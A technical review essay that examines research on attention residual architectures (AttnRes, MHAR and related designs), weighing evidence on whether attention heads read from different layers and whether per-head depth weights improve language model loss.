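
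The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". Luger and colleagues then found the earlier head that had put the Zambia feature there. It attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian organisation, and wrote the features that the later head's keys read. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted each of the other 51 African countries instead, the median attention was 0.27. This is an example of key composition in a production model, although the swap tests how the later head responds to the country, not what the earlier head contributes.

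HeadVis also suggests that a head's depth profile can depend on which behaviour the head is performing. An early-layer head in Haiku 3.5 has three separate behaviours. It links the two halves of a year such as 1776, links the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one to work out the width of a line. Character-counting heads in the previous layer contribute to the line-break behaviour. For years, the key feature is the token "1", which the embedding could supply. If it does, a profile averaged over all tokens would describe none of these behaviours well.

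The head may also not be the right unit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. The pieces they found in attention modules usually spanned several heads. When several heads share one computation, their separate depth profiles can make a single read look like several.

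### Which layer gets the credit

Even a perfect measurement of a head's inputs wouldn't show where the information in them was first computed. A later layer can copy an earlier layer's result to a new direction or a different token, and the share formula then attributes the result to the later layer. In the indirect-object circuit, head 9.9's queries read from the inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, which got their information about the repeated name from heads in layers 0, 3, 5 and 6. A query profile for head 9.9 would point to layers 7 and 8, even though earlier layers detected the repetition.

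Overwriting causes the opposite problem. If layer 10 cancels something layer 3 wrote, both layers can have large shares of opposite sign even though the head receives almost nothing from the two combined. If layer 10 replaces the old content with an improved version, layer 10's share includes whatever it took from layer 3.

Which layers a head appears to read from depends on how far back the researcher traces. Chen and colleagues pass the credit for a prediction from each component to the components that fed it, until all of it reaches the token embeddings. After one step, the credit belongs to the components that wrote last. After the final step, every head counts as reading entirely from the embeddings. A claim that a head depends on layer 3 therefore has to specify how far back the researcher traced.

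Their interaction scores do predict real effects when summed over all later heads. In five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they removed single components from the input to all later attention modules and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the summed score and the damage averaged 0.72 to 0.86. But this doesn't validate the profile of any one head.

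Layer 0 also receives a lot of credit whatever the text is about. Chen and colleagues compared sentences that repeat a name with controls that don't. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, supplied 4.39% of the credit flowing into the inhibition heads when a name was repeated and 0.21% when it wasn't. Head 0.11 supplied a larger share that barely changed, 13.86% with a repeated name and 14.40% without. If most heads receive such a constant contribution from layer 0, their raw profiles will look more alike than the information they use really is. Measuring how each profile changes between matched texts would help remove that contribution, but not every task has a suitable control.

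## Do trained heads disagree about which layers to read?

Researchers have to reconstruct an ordinary attention head's depth profile from the head's weights and inputs. A model with MHAR computes its depth weights explicitly, one set for each slice of the vector, which makes them much easier to compare. Luo and colleagues compared these weights in a trained MHAR model and also looked for suppressed disagreement in AttnRes models, which have only one query per read. Both measurements seem to show that parts of the vector favour different layers, but the one on AttnRes models can indicate disagreement where there is none.

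### Eight routing heads in one model

The MHAR model has about one billion parameters, 36 transformer blocks and eight routing heads at each read. For each head, Luo and colleagues averaged the depth weights over tokens and then subtracted the average across all eight heads. If the eight heads give a source an average weight of 0.30 and one head gives it 0.58, that head's deviation is 0.28.

The largest deviations in the published map are about this size, both above and below the average. When random queries of the same length replaced the trained ones, deviations reached only 0.067. The eight-head average includes the head itself, so a head 0.28 above that average is 0.32 above the average of the other seven.

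The map also correlated at 0.77 with a map computed from separate text. If both maps are equally noisy, about 77% of the variation in each is stable and the rest depends on the text. This repeatability rules out sampling noise, but random queries would give repeatable deviations too. The evidence that training produced the differences is that the deviations are four times as large in trained heads as with random queries. Heads with different average profiles must also differ on individual tokens, because averaging over tokens can't create differences between heads.

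The largest deviation from the average profile is a poor measure of how much the heads differ overall. Suppose a read has two sources and the average profile across eight heads is (0.5, 0.5). If one head has (0.78, 0.22) and the other seven have (0.46, 0.54), the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the heads is 0.02 nats. If four heads have (0.78, 0.22) and four have (0.22, 0.78), it is 0.17 nats. The largest deviation is 0.28 in both cases. Luo and colleagues don't give a divergence for the whole set of heads, which would distinguish one unusual head from a general split.

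They report that the heads' deviations are nearly uncorrelated with one another, and conclude that the heads carry different links rather than copies of one. This conclusion needs some care because deviations from an average add up to zero. If eight heads have deviations of equal size and every pair has the same correlation r, then 1 + 7r = 0, so r = −1/7. The deviations of eight unrelated heads would therefore have a correlation of about −0.14, not 0.

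The average correlation is also −0.14 when four heads share one pattern and the other four have its exact opposite. Each head then correlates at +1 with three others and at −1 with four, which averages to −1/7. An average close to zero is therefore nearly guaranteed and can't show that the heads are independent. Correlations near zero for individual pairs would be evidence of independence, because they would rule out two opposite groups.

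Heads can also deviate from their average profile because they favour the same source to different degrees. For example, scores of (1, 0) and (4, 0) give profiles of (0.73, 0.27) and (0.98, 0.02), which both favour the first source but each differ from their average by 0.13. At a single read, differences in strength alone would usually produce strong positive or negative correlations between heads. If the reported correlations combine several reads, though, strong positive and negative correlations could cancel out.

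The map covers only the first ten reads, in the first five blocks, and omits later reads, where a head can draw on as many as 72 sources. The token embedding is the only source available at the first read, and the tenth can draw on the embedding and nine sublayer outputs. The map therefore shows only the heads' preferences among very early sources. Luo and colleagues don't name the sources that particular heads favour, and they list what individual routing heads learn to attend to as a question for future work.

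### Cutting a single query into slices

The other measurement uses AttnRes models that Luo and colleagues had trained with one query per read. They cut each trained query into four slices and cut the normalized sources in the same way. Applying a softmax to one slice's scores gives the depth profile that the slice would produce on its own. They then compared this profile, aₛ, with the profile α that the model actually uses:

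KL(aₛ ‖ α) = Σᵢ aₛᵢ ln(aₛᵢ / αᵢ)

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two profiles are the same. Averaged over slices and reads, it came to:

| Parameters | Width | Blocks | Trained query | Random query | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 512 | 12 | 0.273 | 0.038 | 0.235 |
| 124M | 768 | 12 | 0.311 | 0.030 | 0.281 |
| 350M | 1,024 | 24 | 0.570 | 0.058 | 0.512 |
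| 1B | 1,280 | 36 | 0.701 | 0.095 | 0.606 |

Luo and colleagues interpret the last column as learned disagreement between parts of the vector, which a single query has to suppress. On this view, the disagreement grows with model size, as expected from their argument for MHAR.

The models differ in depth as well as width, so the 124-million-parameter model serves as a control for depth. It has the same 12 blocks and 25 sources as the smallest model but is 1.5 times as wide. It also has more attention heads and larger MLPs, so width isn't quite the only change. The trained figure rose by 14% and the difference from the random query by 20%. The widening also increased MHAR's advantage in loss over a single query. In another control, Luo and colleagues matched the number of sources across model sizes, and the median KL still roughly doubled.

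They had also suspected that a single query does more harm when the sources are more alike. The average cosine similarity between sources rose from 0.060 in the smallest model to 0.114 at 350 million parameters, then fell to 0.087 at one billion, so they rely on the KL figures instead.

### How agreement can look like disagreement

The KL measure has a problem that follows from Luo and colleagues' formulas, though they don't discuss it. The shared query's score for a source is the sum of the four slices' scores. When the slices agree, the gaps between sources are larger in the sum than in any one slice, so the shared profile is sharper than each slice's own profile.

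Suppose all four slices give two sources the scores (1, 0). Each slice on its own would produce the profile (0.73, 0.27). The shared scores are (4, 0), which produce the profile (0.98, 0.02), and the KL divergence between the two profiles is 0.51. This divergence is higher than the trained figure for either of the two smaller models, even though the slices agree completely.

The average KL can be split exactly into two parts. Write ā for the average of the four slices' profiles, and JS for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

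average KL(aₛ ‖ α) = JS + KL(ā ‖ α)

JS measures disagreement between the slices. The other term measures how far the shared profile is from the slices' average, and it can be large without any disagreement. Three made-up cases show how the total can mislead:

| Scores from the four slices | Shared profile | Average KL | JS | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with (1, 0) | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
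| Two with (1, 0), two with (0, 0) | (0.88, 0.12) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Two with (1, 0), two with (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

In these cases the average KL falls as the disagreement rises. Luo and colleagues warn that their figure is an upper-bound proxy for the disagreement between independent heads, because the slices belong to one query. The identity implies that the average KL can't be lower than the divergence between the slices, but the average can be much higher, and it doesn't limit how much separately trained heads could differ.

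The largest measured KL could also arise without disagreement. Suppose a read has 73 sources and four identical slices, each of which scores one source 1.16 higher than the rest. A slice alone would give that source a weight of 0.04, while the shared query gives it 0.59. The KL is then 0.70, about the same as in the billion-parameter model.

### Why the random query doesn't settle it

A random query is a good way to check whether the geometry of the sources could produce the result by itself, but it's a poor check on sharpness. A random direction usually picks up little of the differences between the sources, so its scores are flatter than those of a trained query of the same length. The slices of a random query are also unrelated, so they don't reinforce one another as agreeing slices do.

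When scores are small, a slice's KL is roughly half the variance, across sources, of the other three slices' combined score. If each slice's scores have variance v, the KL is about 4.5v when all four slices agree and about 1.5v when they are unrelated. By this approximation, four agreeing slices would match the trained figure for the smallest model, 0.273, if their scores were only about one and a half times as spread out as those of the random query.

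The same objection applies to the growth in KL with width. A wider model could have a higher KL because its slices disagree more, or because its query separates the sources more sharply. Luo and colleagues point out that the excess over the random query is largest at one billion parameters, where using a single query raises the loss most. But a shared profile that is too sharp might explain that rise in loss just as well as disagreement between slices would.

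They also found that the result was the same whether each slice was a continuous run of entries or took its entries from all the attention heads in turn. But we'd also expect this if most of the KL came from adding up the slices' scores, since the scores add up to the same total however the query is divided into four slices.

Sharpness's contribution to the measured KL depends on the shared profiles and can't be determined from their largest weights alone. Suppose four slices agree on a profile over 73 sources. If one source had a weight of 0.2 and the rest were spread evenly, the KL would be 0.13. If five sources had 0.19 each and the others split the remaining 0.05, it would be about 1.8.

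A flat shared profile may reflect compromise, since opposing slices cancel in the last row of the table, but similar sources can also flatten a profile. According to the project page for *Delta Attention Residuals*, replacing the running total makes this worse. When the read was added to the total instead, still with one query, the largest weight averaged 0.62, compared with 0.35 when the read replaced the total.

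Comparing the slices with one another would remove the sharpness problem, because identical profiles have zero divergence however sharp they are. But a difference between slices still wouldn't show that they would benefit from reading different layers, because an AttnRes model never uses the separate profiles, and training adjusts only their combined effect. One slice could score a source highly just because its entries happen to identify that source, while the other slices carry the content the model needs. Large scores in two slices can also cancel, with no effect on the model.

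The comparison of MHAR's routing heads avoids both problems. Eight heads with the same profile would have zero deviation, however sharp that profile was, and the model uses each head's profile to build its input. Most of the evidence that trained heads disagree therefore comes from that map, even though it covers only one model and its earliest reads. A better random comparison would match the spread of the trained heads' scores instead of the length of their queries, because heads with more widely spread scores can differ more.

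### Other trained depth reads

*Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals* provides a cleaner comparison, although it is between query-key and value reads, not between heads. Both reads start uniform, so the divergence of about 0.22 nats between them developed in training. This is nearly a third of the maximum for two profiles, and it is spread across the layers rather than coming from one unusual layer.

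The parallel streams in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* also favour different sources, but the design makes this more likely. It passes the sources through convolutions that cover different spans of preceding tokens, so each stream scores a different version of the same sources. MHAR's heads also score different inputs, because each has its own slice of the vector, so a random query in the same slices is a useful comparison.

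Other designs address the original question more directly because their depth weights belong to ordinary attention heads. In the model of Gerasimov and colleagues, every head learns its own weights for the keys and values of earlier layers. They report a map of the absolute values of these weights, averaged over heads. In it, layers 2 to 4 rely heavily on the keys and values computed from the token embedding, and the last layers draw again on the first two sets of keys and values. Determining whether all the heads in a late layer do this or just a few would require the separate weights for each head.

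Zhu and colleagues show maps for a few individual heads, chosen at random from four layers of a 36-layer model with 700 million parameters. Heads that attend sharply to nearby tokens still give some weight to the depth entries, while heads with broader attention tend to give them more. These heads therefore differ in how much they draw on earlier layers, but Zhu and colleagues don't measure whether the layers they draw on most also differ. With so few heads and no random comparison, the maps are better as illustrations than as evidence of how common the differences are.

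### Differences in weight and differences in effect

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* compares depth weights with their effects on predictions in a Block AttnRes model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 blocks. In each of 200 prompts, the model had to retrieve the value that matched a key. The paper sets the weight on one kind of source to zero, rescales the other weights to sum to one, and measures how much the log-probability of the right answer falls.

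| Read before | Source removed | Average weight | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Group in progress | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| MLP | Token embedding | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Attention | Older finished groups | 0.368 | 1.89 |
| Attention | Group in progress | 0.338 | 2.44 |
| Attention | Latest finished group | 0.099 | 0.02 |

Before MLPs, the embedding had less than half the weight of the group in progress but about five times the effect. Before attention modules, the latest finished group had about a tenth of the weight and almost no effect. The weights are averages at the final token of prompts the model answered correctly, and other tasks might use the sources differently.

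Removing the embedding from MLP reads mattered only in the first third of the layers, and removing older groups from attention reads mattered only in the last third. If MHAR models behave similarly, the published map leaves out the reads where access to distant layers matters most.

An equivalent test for MHAR would replace one routing head's profile with the average of all eight and measure the change in the model's predictions. If the predictions did not change, a deviation of 0.28 would be of little interest. Luo and colleagues argue that intervening on a finished model puts it in a state that did not occur in training. Its predictions might get worse for that reason alone, even if a model trained with a shared profile would have done just as well. They therefore compared models trained with different numbers of routing heads.

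## Does letting heads read different layers improve the model?

The Kimi Team and Luo and colleagues both gave separate slices of the vector their own depth weights, but they drew opposite conclusions. The Kimi Team's test is a single row in a table of *Attention Residuals*. When the team split each read of Block AttnRes into 16 slices in the 16-block model with 436 million active parameters, loss rose from 1.746 to 1.752. The plain residual had a loss of 1.766, so the split version kept about two thirds of the improvement over it. The team concluded that the best mixture of layers is "largely uniform across channels" (the entries of the vector).

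The Kimi Team reports one figure for each version, so the effect of chance is unknown. In Su's repeated runs of a model of similar size, the loss of ordinary AttnRes had a standard deviation of about 0.001. If the Kimi Team's models vary as little, a difference of 0.006 is probably real. Even then, the result shows only that 16 slices were worse than one, because the team didn't try two, four or eight.

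### Results on curated text

Luo and colleagues trained models of three sizes for 20,000 steps on a filtered corpus with a lot of science, code and synthetic text. A single evaluation of their largest model can be off by about 0.07, so they averaged the last eleven evaluations.

| Parameters | Plain residual | One query | MHAR | MHAR with 16 heads | Gain of MHAR over one query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
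| 100M | 3.031 | 2.970 | 2.969 | 2.996 | 0.001 |
| 350M | 2.997 | 2.876 | 2.848 | 2.895 | 0.028 |
| 1B | 2.894 | 2.759 | 2.754 | 2.825 | 0.006 |

The gains were calculated from unrounded losses. The published table labels the MHAR column as eight heads for every model, but the description of the experiment implies four for the smallest model.

At 100 million and one billion parameters, nearly all of the improvement came from adding the depth read itself. Letting heads read different layers added 0.001 and 0.006, respectively, which is too little to distinguish from chance with one run per configuration. The gain of 0.028 at 350 million parameters is larger, but it also comes from one run.

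With 16 heads, the loss was higher than with one query at every size, by 0.026, 0.019 and 0.066. The two groups therefore agree about 16 heads, the only head count both tested. Luo and colleagues don't mention the Kimi Team's test, although they build directly on AttnRes and compare their method with it.

MHAR was also tested on text from outside the training corpus. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, was 9% lower than the plain residual's at 100 million parameters and about 20% lower at the two larger sizes. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 2.4, 3.8 and 7.2 percentage points higher at the three sizes. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, MHAR scored 2 points lower in the smallest model and 1.5 and 2.5 points higher in the others, all within the noise of a 200-question sample. These tests didn't include a single-query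 model, so the split's contribution can't be isolated.

### Results on web text

The case for splitting looks much stronger on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Luo and colleagues tried three peak learning rates for each method. The table gives each method's best loss:

| Parameters | Plain residual | One query | MHAR | Gain of MHAR over one query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 3.336 | 3.297 | 3.287 | 0.010 |
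| 350M | 3.290 | 3.328 | 3.210 | 0.118 |
| 1B | 3.175 | 3.279 | 3.111 | 0.168 |

In the two larger models, a single query did worse than the plain residual. Its best learning rate in those models was 0.0005, while the plain residual and MHAR did best with 0.001. With every method at 0.001, MHAR's lead at one billion parameters was 0.204, so using each method's best rate removes some of the gap but not most of it. However, the sweep was coarse. The lowest rate, 0.0001, left every model badly undertrained, and MHAR and the plain residual did best at the highest rate tried.

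Three runs per method, all at a rate of 0.0005, show that the pattern isn't an accident of one seed. The table gives the change in loss from the plain residual, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Parameters | One query | MHAR |
|---|---|---|
| 100M | −0.043 ± 0.003 | −0.045 ± 0.007 |
| 350M | −0.005 ± 0.015 | −0.090 ± 0.004 |
| 1B | +0.093 ± 0.049 | −0.071 ± 0.002 |

At 100 million parameters, MHAR and the single query were indistinguishable. At one billion, MHAR gave almost the same improvement each time, while the single query was 0.04 to 0.16 worse than the plain residual.

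Training for three times as long did not change the ranking of the methods, but it may have narrowed MHAR's lead over the single query. After 60,000 steps, MHAR was 0.056 better than the plain residual at 350 million parameters and 0.062 better at one billion. The single query was 0.018 worse than the plain residual at one billion, so MHAR led it by 0.080, about half its average lead in the three-seed runs.

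Luo and colleagues also widened the smallest model from 512 to 768 entries while keeping its 12 blocks. MHAR's lead over a single query grew from 0.009 to 0.020, which they take as evidence that using a single query does more harm in wider models. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from one run. Averaged over three seeds, the lead at the smaller width was only 0.002, so a change of 0.011 could easily be chance.

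The best number of heads was similar on both corpora. In a sweep at one billion parameters on web text, the loss was 3.270 with one head, 3.132 with four, 3.129 with eight and 3.173 with 16. Going from eight heads to 16 raised the loss by 0.044, compared with 0.071 on the curated corpus. But 16 heads were far better than one on web text and clearly worse than one on curated text. The main difference between the corpora is that a single head fell further behind the best setting on web text.

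### Why the single query failed on web text

The single query did worse than the plain residual partly because the web runs started the queries at random. The Kimi Team starts them at zero because training is otherwise unstable. Luo and colleagues later corrected this and report that, at one billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.0005, the single query's deficit fell from 0.082 to 0.018. Even then, it did not beat the plain residual at its tuned rate. They give no matching figure for MHAR. If its lead over the plain residual stayed at the three-seed average of 0.071, the gap between one query and several would be about 0.09.

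Random initialization probably hurts one query more than several. If the query entries started with a standard deviation of 0.02, like the model's other weights, the single query's initial scores in the largest model would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, because each score sums 1,280 random terms. Each of MHAR's eight slices sums only 160 terms, so its scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.25. The single query would therefore start by weighting some arbitrary layers much more heavily than others, and training would have to undo this.

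Initialisation can't explain all of the results. With queries initialised to zero and the same learning rate, the single query was 0.134 better than the plain residual on curated text but 0.018 worse on web text. Luo and colleagues conclude that a single query isn't robust to changes in the training data, and that extra heads protect against this without a drawback.

Other researchers have trained a single query on web text without this problem. González-Martínez and colleagues also used FineWeb-Edu and tuned the learning rate for each method. In their 400-million-parameter model, perplexity was 12.73 with the plain residual, 12.35 with full AttnRes and 12.12 with the grouped version. The grouped version also did better than the plain residual in their 1.5-billion-parameter model. The reductions in loss were between 0.02 and 0.05. Su also improved on the plain residual using filtered web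 text.

The amount of training is a more likely explanation than the use of web text. Going by the batch sizes they report, Luo and colleagues trained their billion-parameter model on about 0.66 billion tokens in 20,000 steps, and on about two billion in the longer run. González-Martínez and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

The 0.17 lead on web text is real within those experiments, but the single-query baseline had trained badly. The lead shows that several heads work better than one query under these conditions. It's a poor estimate of how much splitting would improve a single query that trains well, and the results on curated data are a better guide to that.

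### Why 16 heads did worse

Narrow slices can't fully explain why 16 heads did worse than a single query, unless the minimum useful width grows with the model. The Kimi Team's 16 slices had 73 entries each. Luo and colleagues' two larger models also did worse with 16 heads than with a single query on curated text, and their slices had 64 and 80 entries. But in a sweep on web text at 100 million parameters, eight heads with slices of 64 entries did best when the model had eight sets of keys and values.

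Luo and colleagues suggest using no more routing heads than key-value heads, because narrower slices split information that one group of attention heads uses together. But each attention head reads the whole joined vector through its own matrices, so no group of heads has a slice of its own. Their results also fit the simpler explanation that cutting the vector into more slices splits more features, wherever the boundaries fall.

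Scoring with few entries doesn't seem harmful by itself. In Su's model with eight groups of sublayers, using 16 of the 1,024 entries to score the sources gave a loss of 2.958, compared with 2.974 using all 1,024. But that model needs only one part of the vector to identify the useful sources, while a model with 16 routing heads needs all 16 parts to do so.

Narrower scoring might explain MHAR's gains. The 350-million-parameter MHAR model gained 0.028 over one query. Su's models had the same width and the same 128 scoring entries, but only a single depth profile. They gained 0.029 with eight groups and 0.013 with every sublayer as a separate source, as in MHAR. The data and training differ too much for a direct comparison, so it will be unclear how much of MHAR's gain depends on having several profiles until someone trains a narrow single query alongside it.

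The Kimi Team also tested the split only in the grouped design, where each read has at most about nine sources, while MHAR's from-scratch models could draw on up to 73. With fewer sources, the slices have fewer ways to differ in what they read. Finally, the Kimi Team's model was trained on 88 billion tokens, more than 30 times as many as any MHAR model in the main comparison. An advantage that comes mainly from faster early learning could disappear over such a long training run.

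### Giving groups of attention heads their own reads

Neither test lets attention heads choose their own layers. The variant that comes closest gives each group of attention heads that share keys and values its own full-width query and its own mixture of the sources. Luo and colleagues compared it with MHAR on web text:

| Parameters | MHAR | Separate read for each group of attention heads |
|---|---|---|
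| 100M | 3.330 | 3.333 |
| 350M | 3.225 | 3.223 |
| 1B | 3.213 | 3.229 |

The differences are far smaller than the noise of about 0.07 in these figures, which come from one final evaluation of one run. Luo and colleagues say they found no benefit, but they don't treat this as evidence that the two designs are equivalent. Noise of this size could hide a benefit as large as MHAR's 0.028 on curated text.

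The comparison can detect a large effect of slicing. In the variant, each group gets a mixture in which every source has one weight, so no feature changes direction. If slicing into four or eight parts did serious damage, the variant should have done clearly better. But the comparison doesn't include a model with a single shared read, so it can't show whether either version benefits from having several.

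Gerasimov and colleagues tested a model in which each attention head has its own weights over earlier layers' keys and values. After training on about 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a model with one billion parameters had 1.15% lower perplexity than an ordinary transformer, or 0.91% lower when groups of heads shared keys and values. Both are reductions in loss of about 0.01. The heads gain both access to earlier layers and separate weights, so this comparison can't show how much each contributes.

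### Later tests of related designs

Later papers cite the two results but test other ways of separating the reads. The best-replicated gain comes from *Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals*, in which queries and keys share one depth read and values have another. The second read lowered loss on FineWeb-Edu relative to Block AttnRes in all ten pairs of runs with matching seeds and data. The average reduction was 0.030 at 120 million parameters and 0.025 at 343 million.

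Controls in the smaller model suggest that the gain depends on reading different layers. After half a billion tokens, the loss was 3.542 with one read and 3.499 with two. The loss was 3.541 when the model computed both reads but averaged them before use, and 3.539 when the value read kept equal weights on all sources. Each control was run only once. The main comparison may also be confounded, because four of the five larger models with two reads used different code for the depth read than the models they were compared with.

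The advantage shrank as training continued, from 0.065 after 250 million tokens to 0.030 after two billion in the smaller models, and from 0.066 to 0.025 in the larger ones. The paper cites MHAR but doesn't test it. If MHAR's advantage shrinks in the same way, its results after 0.66 billion tokens overstate what a fully trained model would gain.

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* argues that the Kimi Team got its result because a layer's output is a coherent whole, which is damaged when it is cut into slices. Its own method gives each of four queries the full width. In a model with ten billion parameters, this lowered loss only from 1.867 to 1.862 when all four queries read identical copies of the sources. The gain is little evidence about the value of separate profiles, because the model adds the four results with one weight each, which again leaves every source with a single overall weight.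 Loss fell further, to 1.847, when the copies also included information from preceding tokens.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the model keeps several residual streams and reads them through gates. According to *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, these gates act on each entry of the vector separately, so different parts of the vector can draw on the streams in different proportions. The model's loss was 1.707, compared with 1.711 for Block AttnRes. This small difference could come from the way the model writes to its streams as well as from the gates, so the comparison doesn't show whether letting parts of the vector read differently helps.

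### Adding MHAR to an existing model

Luo and colleagues also added MHAR to Marin-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters that was released before its final phase of training. They used the additive design from *Delta Attention Residuals*, which keeps the ordinary running total. A gate on the read started at zero, so the converted model initially gave the same outputs as the original. Each read had eight routing heads and at most nine sources. They trained the converted model and an unmodified control on the same ten billion tokens, with the same schedule.

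| Test | Control | With MHAR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.6 | 39.2 |

On GSM8K, the model with MHAR correctly answered 123 questions that the control got wrong, while the control correctly answered 81 that the MHAR model got wrong. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. On GPQA, the counts were 27 and 13, a split with a 3.8% probability, which isn't strong evidence when there are six tests. The other four scores showed no statistically significant difference, and the difference in training loss stayed far smaller than the variation between batches. These probabilities account for the choice of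 questions but not for differences between training runs, and each model was trained only once.

More importantly, the experiment has no single-query version. It tests whether adding a depth read to a trained model helps, but one profile could have produced the same gain on GSM8K as eight.

### The cost in speed

MHAR runs at the same speed and uses the same memory as AttnRes with one query, so even a tiny reliable gain would justify splitting the query. The depth read is what slows training, because it has to load every earlier output again at every sublayer. On one H100 graphics processor, an ordinary compiled version of MHAR trained at 54%, 32% and 23% of the plain model's speed at the three sizes. Luo and colleagues wrote specialised GPU code that raised this to 88%, 71% and 55%, with almost the same peak memory as the plain model.

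They estimate that, on curated text, a plain model would need 1.3, 1.8 and 1.7 times as much computation to match MHAR's loss at the three model sizes. Each MHAR training step takes 1.14, 1.41 and 1.82 times as long. For the same training time, MHAR would reach a lower loss at the two smaller sizes and a slightly higher loss at one billion parameters. These estimates are rough because they depend on a curve fitted to three short runs. Grouping the sublayers should remove most of the slowdown, since the Kimi Team measured an overhead of less than 4% with Block AttnRes. But only the Kimi Team has published a test comparing a split grouped read with a whole one, and that test used 16 heads.
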